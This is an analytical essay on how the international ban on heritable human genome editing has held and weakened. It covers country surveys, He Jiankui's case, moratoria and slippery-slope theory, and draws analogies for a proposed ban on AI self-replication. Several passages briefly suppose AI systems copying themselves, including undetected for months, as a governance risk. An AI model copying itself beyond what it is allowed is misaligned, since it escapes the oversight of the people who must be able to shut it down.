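The fullest count is by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They looked for laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* breaks down the results, separating edits meant for a pregnancy from edits that stay in the laboratory:

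| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on the question | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 prohibit it and none permits it. The Center, an advocacy organisation whose staff wrote the survey with two researchers at Dalhousie University, emphasises this near-consensus. The other 28 of the 106 countries surveyed had no policy on heritable editing, and ten of those had no relevant document at all. The lack of a policy does not always amount to permission, since a clinic may still need a general licence, but a scientist looking for a place to do this work could start with those 28 countries.

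The survey counts a guideline in the same way as a criminal statute. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* gives a smaller count that separates them. Of 39 countries, 25 had a ban in legislation and four, including China and Japan, had one in guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce. Nine were ambiguous and one was merely restrictive. The survey also does not predict how courts would apply a ban. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier* that it classified countries from close readings of the texts, without speculating about future cases.

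The 2020 totals also do not show how many bans came before the technology. Benin's entry in the survey's *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, for example, is a law from December 2015. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* (Araki and Ishii, 2014) provides a narrower check for the earlier period. It examined 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, where one would expect relatively liberal laws, and found that 13 prohibited heritable modification. The exception was the United States, which relied on the FDA and the NIH.

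### Who enforced the limit, and what they could see

Prosecutors had little to do before 2015. The everyday work fell to people who controlled something that a scientist needed.

Funders could refuse to support an experiment before it began. The NIH committee turned away germline proposals, and American law barred federal money from any research that used human embryos, but neither measure stopped privately funded laboratories. Journals could act only after the experiment, when an editor could ask for proof of ethical approval and refuse a paper without it. Refusal would have mattered less to a company that sold treatments than to a university scientist, who relied on publication for much of the credit that makes academic research worthwhile.

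Licensing bodies and fertility clinics were in the strongest position to enforce the ban, because an edited embryo cannot become a child unless a doctor transfers it to a womb. British law restricts that step. Clinics may implant only embryos that meet the legal definition of "permitted embryos", while researchers with a licence may do other things to embryos that will never leave the laboratory. An inspector can therefore ask which embryos a clinic transferred and where they came from, without having to guess a scientist's long-term intentions.

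A violation would have been hardest to notice during editing, which looks like embryo research that many countries allow, and after birth, when the child looks like any other. A laboratory could compare the child's DNA with that of both parents, but someone would first need a reason to ask for the test, and small new mutations also occur naturally. Transferring the embryo to the uterus leaves records and witnesses, although a clinic that took part willingly could hide the records and keep the witnesses quiet. The first known births from edited embryos, which resulted from He Jiankui's experiment in 2018, became public because he announced them, as Christian (2022) recounts in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*.

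### The ban as it stood in 2015

On **clarity**, the ban did well in its central case. A doctor who transferred an embryo with deliberately edited genes would have known that nearly every country with a policy on the practice forbade it. The ban was less clear about what else it covered. *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention (2019)* argues that most academic writers misread Article 13 as a ban on all germline editing, when it forbids only clinical use. If specialists can disagree about so basic a point, Article 13 is less clear than its short text makes it look.

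New techniques also made legal definitions harder to apply. British law in 1990 defined an embryo by completed fertilisation. The cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep involves no fertilisation, so Parliament had to pass an emergency law in 2001 to close the gap. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics? (2021)* uses this case to argue against bright lines drawn around objects such as "the embryo" or "the germline". Scientists can already turn ordinary body cells into cells that can become eggs or sperm, so in theory any cell might belong to the germline. The chapter favours regulating practices instead, and cites the British category of permitted embryos as a good example. But that category is a closed list of what a clinic may implant, which is itself a bright line, drawn at the transfer. The chapter's argument is therefore stronger against badly placed lines than against fixed lines in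 general.

**Verifiability** was moderate. Countries that licensed and inspected clinics had a good chance of detecting a violation, while others depended mostly on staff disclosing it or scientists publishing it. No international body could check whether countries that had ratified the treaty were enforcing it.

The ban's **stability** depended on two kinds of support, which better technology would affect in opposite ways. One was the concern that the Council of Europe's explanatory report calls the "ultimate fear", the production of people, or entire groups, with chosen characteristics. Better technology makes that fear more pressing. The other was concern about safety, as in Anderson's conditions, which technical progress steadily removes. A politician could vote for the ban for either reason, and while editing was both dangerous and impractical, nobody had to say which reason mattered.

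Charo argues that the first reason is not strong. People predicted that prenatal testing in the 1970s and in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s would damage family life or deepen prejudice against disabled people, and she argues that neither happened. She adds that edits in a limited number of children would hardly change the human gene pool. This history is a good reason not to assume the worst, although choosing among a couple's embryos gives parents much less control than editing them. If she is right, the ban rests mainly on safety and should end when the procedure is safe enough.

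In 2015, after long consultation, Britain made an exception for mitochondrial replacement, allowing it under licence. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors combine the main DNA of the intended mother's egg with healthy mitochondria from a donor. This edits no gene, but a daughter can pass the new combination on to her children. The exception was deliberate and narrow, but it came once a heritable technique was workable and patients wanted it.

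### Did the rule hold, or was there nothing to hold back?

Before 2012, techniques for modifying genes were too inefficient to be practical for making genetically altered people. From the early 1980s, researchers could add genes to mice by injecting DNA into fertilised eggs, but only a small share of the animals took up the new gene, and its location in their DNA was unpredictable. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen spot, was far more precise and cheaper. Even so, when a Chinese team tried it in 2015 on human embryos that could not develop normally, only a few gained the intended change.

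A simple calculation shows how little a clean record proves in these conditions. Suppose we think it equally likely that the ban stops every attempt and that it stops none. Suppose also that, without an effective ban, the chance of somebody making an attempt would have been 2 per cent a year, because the technique was so poor. The chance of 15 quiet years with a useless ban is then 0.98^15, or about 74 per cent. With a perfect ban it is 100 per cent. After 15 years without an attempt, our confidence in the ban should rise only from 50 per cent to

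1 / (1 + 0.74) ≈ 57 per cent.

If the technique worked well and the yearly chance of an attempt were 30 per cent, ten years without one would raise confidence in the ban to about 97 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate the reasoning, which also applies to AI. If a ban on self-replication were adopted before AI systems could replicate, the lack of violations in that period would not show that the ban worked.

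A third explanation is that few people had much to gain from heritable editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Hildt notes that in rare cases, such as when both parents have sickle-cell disease, editing would be a couple's only way to have a healthy child of their own. Demand was therefore weak, which would have protected even a badly enforced ban.

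The early ban was still useful. It was easy to adopt, since no company had to close and no patient lost a treatment, and it meant that anyone who later wanted to proceed had to argue for a change in the law. Hildt observed in 2016 that the arguments for and against heritable editing had not changed, but that the mere availability of a technique was pushing people towards using it. Legislators who had waited until then would have faced a harder debate. The early ban is good evidence that countries can agree on a limit in advance, but it does little to show that the limit will last.

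Better evidence would come from people who were able to cross the line and considered it. Funders, clinics and licensing bodies could disclose how many proposals they refused and whether those proposals were technically credible. If credible proposals went no further after refusal, that would suggest the rule was working. A lack of proposals would be harder to interpret, because people may not ask for what they know is forbidden. Researchers would then have to interview capable scientists to learn whether they had considered it.

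Once the technique worked, researchers could also compare countries. If attempts clustered in the 28 countries without a policy, the bans elsewhere would seem to have deterred people or at least moved them abroad. If capable laboratories made attempts as often in countries with criminal bans as in those without, the law would have made little difference. If nobody tried anywhere, even for couples with no alternative, shared professional norms would be the more likely explanation.

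Before CRISPR, a related technique tested the limit on heritable changes. In the late 1990s, American fertility clinics began injecting material from donors' eggs into the eggs of women who had trouble conceiving. Some of the children carried the donor's mitochondrial DNA, which girls could pass on. There was a general sense that heritable changes were off limits, but no rule clearly stopped the clinics, and doctors went ahead. In 2001 the FDA, which had authority over the clinics, told them that they needed its permission, and they largely gave the procedure up. The case is small and concerns mitochondria rather than edited genes, but the technique was usable and had paying customers, so the clinics had a reason to continue.

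## How the ban on heritable gene editing has fared since 2015

CRISPR made heritable editing possible for any capable scientist with a cooperative fertility clinic, so the ban's first serious test began around 2015. Since then, the laws have held up better than the arguments for them. No country explicitly permits heritable editing, and China has made it a crime. But the scientific bodies that advise governments now mostly treat it as not ready yet, and they have published the steps that could make it ready.

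### From "never" to "not yet"

The permanent ban on heritable gene editing came from law, above all the Oviedo Convention, which prohibits heritable changes whatever their medical benefit. American scientists had left open the possibility of allowing them later since 1985, when an NIH committee qualified its position with the words "at present." After CRISPR arrived, national science academies issued the main international statements, which followed the American approach.

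The American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington in December 2015. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Beyond technical safety, the organisers worried that genetic enhancements for some people could worsen inequality, and that an edit, once in the population, would be hard to remove and would not stay in one country. Still, they wanted people to reconsider the question regularly as science and opinion changed.

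In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further. Its report, *Human Genome Editing*, sets out ten criteria under which regulators could permit trials, such as a serious disease, no reasonable alternative and follow-up over several generations. The committee admitted that terms like "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague" and expected societies to interpret them differently. The committee was proposing to replace a fixed rule with a standard. It explained in *With stringent oversight, heritable human genome editing could be allowed* that caution "does not mean prohibition". Critics at the Center for Genetics and Society objected in *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* that this was a "striking departure" from the policy that dozens of countries had put into law. The committee thought some opponents might accept the criteria because they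 were strict enough to stop every trial. The criteria may have been that strict in 2017, but several depend on evidence that researchers are working to supply.

A second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018. Its organisers still considered clinical use irresponsible, but wrote in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) that it "could become acceptable in the future". They thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", meaning the steps from laboratory research to trials in patients.

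An international commission of 18 members from ten countries worked out those steps in the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). It took no position on whether any country should permit the practice. If a country did, the commission recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, and to couples with no chance, or a very small one, of having an unaffected child of their own. It defined a very small chance as 25 per cent or fewer of a couple's embryos being free of the disease. Couples in this second group must also have tried embryo testing at least once without success.

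If both parents have one copy of a gene variant that causes disease even in a single copy, each passes on the healthy version half the time, so 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of their embryos should be unaffected. They could qualify for editing after one failed attempt at embryo testing. Two carriers of cystic fibrosis could not, because about 75 per cent of their embryos would be unaffected. This rule is much clearer than "reasonable alternatives", but it defines when editing is allowed, and it gives researchers a definite target.

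The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee after the 2018 summit and left safety to the commission. In WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the committee asked the organisation's head to repeat an earlier statement that clinical use would be irresponsible "at this time", and to begin a review of the committee's recommendations within three years. Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, replied that such a judgement "need not necessarily apply tomorrow". In *Human genome editing and moral leadership* (2021), he argued that cooperation on these terms needs constant reaffirmation. A treaty, by contrast, stays in force until someone changes it. Mills also noted that the Council of Europe's bioethics committee had recently declined to reopen Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention.

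The International Society for Stem Cell Research relabelled heritable editing that year from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). The sociologist John Evans was already writing about the "fall" of the barrier between somatic and germline editing. A third summit, in London, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" (Royal Society, *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit*, 2023).

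The condition about public agreement changed too, though not steadily in one direction:

| Statement | What it asked of the public before clinical use |
|---|---|
| 2015 summit (National Academies) | Broad consensus on the proposed use |
| 2017 US committee (National Academies) | Continuing participation and input |
| 2018 summit (National Academies) | No specific role; trials should pay "attention to societal effects" |
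| 2020 commission (National Academies) | Extensive debate and approval, with each country deciding for itself |
| 2023 summit (Royal Society) | Further debate; the minimum conditions are safety, legal permission and oversight |

The 2020 commission restored approval as a condition, but by then each country could decide for itself. This condition was much easier to meet than the consensus called for in 2015, because it required only one willing government.

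### He Jiankui's experiment

Just before the Hong Kong summit, He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV. He Jiankui's team had injected CRISPR into the fertilised eggs to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

The bioethicist Caplan (2019) pointed out in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* that doctors already had ways to stop a father passing HIV to his children. The girls therefore did not need the edit for that purpose. The parents signed a 23-page consent form that gave more space to the control of baby pictures than to the risks. The team was also seeking patents.

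None of the usual gatekeepers exposed the experiment. According to Zou and colleagues, the institution's ethics committee failed to follow the rules. The public learned of the births from journalists and from He Jiankui's own YouTube videos. If he had wanted secrecy more than fame, the public might still not know about the twins.

China's government stopped the work soon after learning of it, and more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine without a licence. Prosecutors had to use that law because China's ban on heritable editing was only in guidelines. The court also disclosed that a third child had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Legislators later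 amended the Civil Code and the Criminal Law. Implanting an edited human embryo in a person or an animal, which is the easiest step to detect, can now be punished by up to seven years in prison.

The near-universal condemnation of He Jiankui's experiment is weaker support for the ban than it looks, because he did so much else wrong. The experiment would have failed even the permissive American criteria of 2017, since there were good alternatives to editing. Caplan condemned it while arguing that safe and effective germline editing "has a place in medicine". Nobody knows how scientists and governments would react if a competent team broke the ban carefully and openly to help a couple who had no other way to have a healthy child of their own.

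Russia provides some evidence that refusals work. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov publicly proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. That July the WHO's head asked regulators not to approve such work, and Russia's health ministry later announced that it would not approve Rebrikov's plan. The WHO committee cited this as a sign that governments had listened. Russian policy already restricted such procedures, so the WHO's request may only partly explain the refusal. Still, Rebrikov is a capable scientist and does not appear to have gone ahead without permission, and there was hardly any evidence of this kind before 2015.

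No further births from edited embryos seem to have come to light in the seven years since He's conviction. Take the invented numbers from the earlier calculation: even odds that the ban works, and a 30 per cent yearly chance of a birth if it does not. A useless ban would then produce seven quiet years with probability 0.7^7, or about 8 per cent, and our confidence in the ban should rise to

1 / (1 + 0.08) ≈ 92 per cent.

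He Jiankui's case is a reason to expect some secrecy. If half of gene-edited births stayed secret, the yearly chance of hearing about one would fall to 15 per cent. The chance of seven quiet years under a useless ban would then be 0.85^7, or about 32 per cent, and our confidence in the ban should reach only about 76 per cent.

### A moratorium that nobody adopted

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists called in *Nature* for a voluntary moratorium on heritable editing, beginning with about five years in which no country would allow it. Somatic treatments and laboratory research on embryos could continue. The WHO's committee declined to endorse a moratorium that month, as Axios reported in *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019), although the committee also called clinical use irresponsible. WHO's *Statement on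 governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019) asked regulators to allow no clinical work until people had properly considered its implications. This request had much the same practical aim as a moratorium, but it set no date or test for when that condition would be met.

In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) raised the fullest objections to a moratorium. They argued that a moratorium is temporary by definition, so its supporters must choose and defend an end date or a triggering event. No state can impose it on another, and researchers may move to the countries with the weakest rules. It could also discourage useful research that it does not cover. They thought treaties and national laws were little better, because negotiations are slow and a law is hard to update once it has become a political cause. They preferred an "informed adaptive consensus", which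 scientists and others in the field would keep revising and which journals, funders, companies and fertility clinics would enforce.

Kaan and colleagues are right about the value of these gatekeepers, who did most of the enforcement before 2015. But a consensus that adapts to the technology cannot also hold it back for long, and the one they propose would give most influence to people who work in the field. Researchers could escape it by moving abroad at least as easily as they could escape a moratorium. Kaan and colleagues count it as a defect that laws are hard to change, but this difficulty also makes a red line last.

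Governments never adopted the proposed moratorium, but its end date still had an effect. In *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* (2024), the medical ethicist Kevin Smith wrote as if an international five-year moratorium had been in force since He's experiment. According to Smith, three other researchers had drafted criteria for clinical trials because they believed it was about to expire. The proposed date was intended to give people time to think, but some of them came to see it as the point when trials might begin.

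### The heritable change that Britain allowed

Britain's category of permitted embryos originally excluded any with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. A 2008 amendment let ministers extend the category to embryos treated to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which made possible the 2015 regulations allowing mitochondrial replacement. A regulator now licenses the procedure patient by patient.

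The government accepted that the change would pass to later generations, but for the purpose of the regulations it defined genetic modification as a heritable change to the DNA in the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria lie outside the nucleus, so the procedure could alter the germline without counting as genetic modification.

There were sensible reasons to treat mitochondrial replacement differently from gene editing. Mitochondria have only 37 genes, and the procedure swaps in a donor's mitochondria without rewriting any DNA. But the older line had depended on whether descendants would inherit a change, and under the new definition an inherited change was no longer enough to cross it. In the United States, the budget paragraph on heritable modification blocks the same procedure.

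Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births under the British programme in 2025. The exception covers only one procedure and one kind of disease, so officials have little room to stretch it. It has stayed narrow, and British clinics still may not implant an embryo with edited genes. But the 2020 commission drew on Britain's experience when it designed its pathway for heritable editing, so the exception gave advocates of editing a working procedure to adapt.

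### Columbia's results and the limits of testing

The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin the ends, which human embryos do badly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried it on embryos about ten years ago, the embryos often lost large pieces of chromosomes or whole chromosomes. Base editing, a newer method, cuts only one strand and changes a single letter of the genetic code.

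Egli's team used base editing on three well-studied genes in single-cell embryos and watched the embryos develop for six or seven days, to the stage when a clinic could implant them. In some experiments every cell had the intended edit and development looked normal, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

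In June 2026, Scientific American reported that the team's draft paper described no large deletions, but that most of the edited embryos were mosaic, meaning their cells did not all have the same DNA. The study *Nature* published in September reported risks that included unintended changes at other sites and large deletions, though these were less frequent than with CRISPR. Egli concluded that safe clinical use was "currently not possible". The results fall short of the 2020 commission's standard, which requires no sign of mosaicism from editing and no more new genetic variants than in comparable unedited embryos.

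The team also found a way to avoid one of the dangers. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains that embryos stopped developing when the researchers supplied some editors as RNA, but that editors supplied as finished proteins were compatible with normal development. The researchers also grew stem cells from the edited embryos to get enough DNA to study the damage in detail. The study gave good reasons to keep the ban, but it also helped researchers work towards safer editing.

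Mosaicism will be harder to deal with, because a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. Smith suggests removing five to ten cells and sequencing each one's entire genome. If 10 per cent of an embryo's cells lack the edit and are evenly mixed with the rest, a five-cell sample will miss them all 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5), and a ten-cell sample 35 per cent of the time. The true miss rates could be higher, because doctors sample cells that will mostly form the placenta.

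The Columbia embryos never became pregnancies, so the experiment did not cross the legal line in most countries. But Alexis Komor, of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that Columbia may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories. Researchers in China had used base editing on embryos since 2017, and in June 2026 the University of Cambridge (2026) announced a British-led study that used it to investigate early development. Few people now defend a limit at the laboratory stage, so the ban on implantation is the main barrier left.

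### Pressure from both sides in 2026

Companies had shown little interest in heritable editing before 2015. By 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were openly working towards it, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Genomic Prediction, which sells genetic tests for embryos, helped fund the Columbia study. Other fertility companies already offer to screen embryos for traits such as height and intelligence, so some parents might want editing to do more than prevent disease.

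The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable standards with international oversight before these businesses go further. Ross blames US limits on federal funding for leaving much of the research to private interests, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). A government that refuses to fund research also can't regulate it through funding conditions.

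*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) opposes heritable editing for at least the next ten years, repeating a call that gene therapy organisations made in 2025. It argues that there is little medical need, that safety is unproven, and that questions of ethics and governance are unresolved. It also wants the moratorium to last until there are strong legal frameworks and society agrees on the technology's use. This is a better design than a date alone because the ban would not lapse automatically after ten years, although someone would still have to decide when society had agreed.

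South Africa briefly looked as if it might be the first country to permit heritable gene editing. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on the practice that Zou and colleagues considered more encouraging than other countries' rules. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation, and the National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section in 2025. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to permit the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). It did conclude that safety would not settle the ethical questions, such as unequal access and the implications for disabled people.

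The withdrawal is encouraging for supporters of the ban because it shows that officials can reverse a step towards permission. But South African lawyers still disagree about whether the section of the National Health Act that prohibits reproductive cloning also covers editing. At the dialogue, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that heritable editing should fall under the constitutional right to make reproductive choices, which would require the state to justify restrictions. If a court agreed, the state would find it harder to prove that editing is unsafe as the technique improved.

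In late November, the debate turned to whether edits must be permanent. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional objection to heritable changes, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). Both had opposed Europe's ban since at least 2017, so the argument is new but their conclusion is not. Still, the argument challenges the 2015 summit's concern that edits would be hard to remove from the population. If doctors could reliably undo an edit, a mistake need not affect every later generation.

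Reversal would not remove the whole objection, however. It could come too late for a child whose early development the edit had already harmed, and it might carry its own risks. Descendants would also need to know about the edit and have access to a clinic that could undo it. An edit that is reversible in principle is therefore much less reassuring than a temporary one, though reversibility may be enough to persuade a legislator whose main worry was permanence.

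### Why a ban based on safety weakens

The ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo has survived a known violation, much better tools and the arrival of investors. The reason commonly given for it used to be that people should not choose their descendants' genes, but has narrowed to the claim that nobody can yet do so safely. This change has not yet fully tested the law, because editing is still unsafe.

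A simple model shows what is likely to happen as it gets safer. Let r be the chance that editing seriously harms a child, H the weight we give to that harm, and B the benefit to the family. Let M be the weight of objections that do not depend on safety, such as unfairness or parents' power over their children's traits. A ban is justified while

r × H + M > B.

Suppose H is 100, B is 1 and M is zero. The ban is then justified until the risk falls to 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every four years, that takes about 17 years. If M is 0.5, the risk has to fall to 0.5 per cent, which takes about 21 years, so modest moral objections only delay the end of a ban that rests mainly on safety. If M is greater than 1, the moral objections outweigh the benefit and can sustain the ban indefinitely, however safe the technology becomes.

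Smith's case for going ahead follows the first pattern. He compares the risks of editing with the roughly 70 new mutations each person has anyway, adds the benefit of preventing disease, and concludes that there are "no sound reasons to delay". Columbia's findings are a good answer to him for now. But the evidence on large deletions from a single laboratory changed enough between June and September 2026 to strengthen the case for the ban, and a later study with better results could remove that answer and weaken the case just as quickly.

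People who object only to the danger can accept that outcome. People who would object even if the technology were safe take a risk when they argue from safety to win wider agreement. They gain allies early but lose them when the technology improves, and by then companies and patients have a stake in going ahead.

AI developers could weaken a ban on self-replication in the same way. If its supporters argue only that nobody can reliably shut down the copies, every successful shutdown test becomes a reason to relax the ban, including tests the developers run themselves. Supporters who also think an AI system should never decide how many copies of itself exist would need to say so when they propose the ban.

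## Placing the line where it will not slide

A ban with good reasons behind it can still fail because of where it sets the limit. If an AI system may make ten copies of itself, people will soon ask why it may not make eleven, a question that does not arise when all copies are banned.

### Why zero is easier to hold than a small number

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how armies trying to destroy each other still observe limits. In the Second World War, the European powers had poison gas but did not use it in battle. A treaty forbade its use, but Schelling thought the treaty only offered a rule that each side could keep as long as the other did.

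Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints his explanation of why that rule was "no gas" and not "some gas". The armies could have limited gas to defending forces or to military targets, and some such rules might have been sensible or fairer to both sides. But each side had to guess which rule the other would follow, and "no gas" was almost the only one that both could guess. A focal point is a place on a scale where separate parties expect one another to stop because it stands out.

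Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If an army may use ten, there is no obvious reason it may not use eleven, or twenty. If it may bomb one important bridge, it will soon find a second that matters almost as much. He wrote that "everybody knows the difference" between nuclear and ordinary bombs, and because all sides expect the first nuclear explosion to change a war, they hesitate to cause it. He did not think the line depended on physics, since a raid with ordinary bombs can release as much energy as a small nuclear weapon.

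People's actions can strengthen or destroy such an expectation. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, and by 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years without their use. Schelling observed that a government that wanted to be free to use them later would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, because people would then have seen them as ordinary. An AI company that disliked a ban on self-copying could easily do something similar by selling early products that copied themselves in harmless and useful ways.

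Schelling was mostly describing bargaining through actions, which leaves little room for detailed terms. With enough time and legal help, he wrote, negotiators could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere. Governments and AI companies have time and lawyers, so they can agree on more complicated limits than wartime enemies could. But they will still have to judge one another's conduct from incomplete evidence, and it is easier to recognise a breach of "none" than a breach of "not too many". Fear of retaliation also kept gas and nuclear weapons out of use, but this kind of deterrence works only if each side can see what the other has done. The whole world would notice a nuclear explosion, but an AI system might copy itself without anyone finding out for months.

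### How one step makes the next easier

People often dismiss slippery slope arguments on the grounds that a sensible society can take one step and refuse the next. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, replies that a society consists of people who disagree. Someone who likes the first step has to ask whether it will lead others to take a second one. Volokh, a law professor, illustrates the ways this can happen with the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them:

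- **Lower costs.** A government that does not know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them. A register gives it a list of addresses, so confiscation becomes cheaper and some voters may find it more attractive.
- **Changed attitudes.** People who have to register their guns may come to see ownership as a privilege that the state grants and can withdraw.
- **Small steps that escape notice.** Busy people may ignore registration because it changes so little. They may ignore the next small measure too, until the measures together amount to something close to confiscation.

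For guns, Volokh finds the cost mechanism fairly plausible but is sceptical of the other two. Anyone who predicts a slide should likewise be able to name the mechanism and explain why it would operate.

Even a good distinction between two steps can fail to prevent a slide. Volokh asks whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there, and a minority of swing voters can be enough to move it. Complicated compromises can also slide because they are hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of obscenity, which American free speech law does not protect. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing that exception, partly because judges found the test so hard to apply.

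The official reason for a step also matters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people tend to assume an existing law has a sound justification, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same one. Suppose a regulator lets AI agents copy themselves "because it makes services more reliable". That reason would justify nearly every kind of copying, including far more kinds than "because a named engineer can shut down every copy" would.

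People may also block a good first step only because they do not trust others to stop there, a problem Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. A firm limit beyond that step can let them accept it, as happened in gene therapy.

### The slope from treatment to enhancement

At a conference in 1971, the theologian Paul Ramsey, one of the fiercest critics of human genetic engineering, accepted that doctors might change the genes of a sick patient. Evans (2020), in *The Human Gene Editing Debate*, suggests that Ramsey could accept this because he presumably trusted two barriers to hold, one between changes to a patient's body and heritable changes, and the other between treating disease and enhancement, such as raising intelligence.

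Evans asks which limits people will go on accepting, not which are right. He pictures the debate as a slope. Somatic treatment of a severe disease, which almost everyone supports, is at the top. Heritable treatment of disease is somewhere between that and the bottom, which is a society that most participants dread. Some have in mind the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which breeds people like products, and others the one in the film *Gattaca*, where the genes parents choose fix their children's place in life.

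Two kinds of vagueness make the slope slippery. *Continuity vagueness* affects anything people measure by degrees. If doctors may help patients to die when their chance of surviving the year is 10 per cent, it is hard to refuse a patient whose chance is 11 per cent. *Similarity vagueness* arises when two cases differ in ways that do not matter morally. Someone who approves of editing genes to prevent heart disease will struggle to explain why breast cancer is different. Evans thinks debates about medical ethics are especially slippery because most participants are academics, whose profession rewards consistency. If they approve of one act and cannot distinguish it from another, they feel bound to approve of both.

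A strong barrier has to separate acts that are hard to describe as the same. The acts above it should also be acceptable, and the acts below it wrong, by every value that matters in the debate.

The barrier between somatic and heritable changes once met both conditions. A somatic change would affect a patient, whom doctors could meet and ask for consent, while a heritable change would affect the human species, which could not consent. A mistake in a patient's body cells would end with that patient, but a heritable mistake could spread to descendants. People who valued safety, humility, equality or respect for nature could all defend the line.

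### How the barrier weakened

Evans traces the barrier's decline partly to a change in who debated it. From the 1970s, American government commissions needed values they could attribute to the whole public, and they settled on autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Bioethicists adopted this list, while theologians, who had defended the barrier by appealing to nature or God's will, largely left the debate.

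Supporters of heritable editing also changed how they described it. In the 1980s and 1990s they began to talk about a future child with a disease, and treated changes to later generations as a side effect. Once there was a sick individual on both sides of the barrier, the value of relieving suffering applied to both.

Embryo testing weakened the barrier further. From 1989, couples could have several embryos tested and choose one without a disease gene, which also affected what their descendants would inherit. Hardly anyone treated this as crossing the barrier. Evans thinks people could have built a strong new barrier at that point, between selecting among a couple's embryos and modifying one, but nobody argued for it.

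The 2017 committee of the US National Academies, of which Evans was a member, compared two groups of couples who carried a genetic disease and wanted a healthy child of their own. The first group could have one through embryo testing. The second could not, in some cases because every embryo they produced would have the disease. Evans argues that none of the values then in use could justify helping the first group and refusing the second. An exception for the second group also looked tiny, since a presentation to the Academies suggested that only a few hundred American couples were unable to use embryo testing at all. People could support the exception without giving up any principle, so it threatened the barrier more than a demand for designer babies would have.

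### Looking for a replacement

Evans then examines what could stop the slide further down:

| Barrier | What parents could do | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Treat disease but not enhance | Many genes only raise the risk of an illness, and people disagree about conditions such as deafness |
| Prevalent variant | Replace a gene with a version common in the population | If a version that 50 per cent of people have is common, why not 49 per cent? |
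| Most prevalent variant | Replace a gene with the single most common version | Most traits that give an advantage depend on many genes |
| Median trait | Raise a child to the middle of the population on a trait, but no higher | People have to agree on which traits to measure, and how |

He finds the last two strong enough to be worth defending. Only one version of a gene can be the most common, so there is no number to negotiate. The median sets a similarly fixed limit for traits such as height, which thousands of gene variants influence. Both can be defended as fair, since they would let parents remove a disadvantage but not buy an advantage.

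Schelling's work makes clear a practical weakness of the median barrier, which is precise but does not stand out. A regulator would have to keep a list of genetic scores, update the median for each and explain to parents why their child may not be slightly above it. Evans himself expects pressure at this point. Some scientists may want to give children rare gene variants that protect against heart disease or cancer, which the barrier would forbid. Parents would argue that healthier children benefit everybody.

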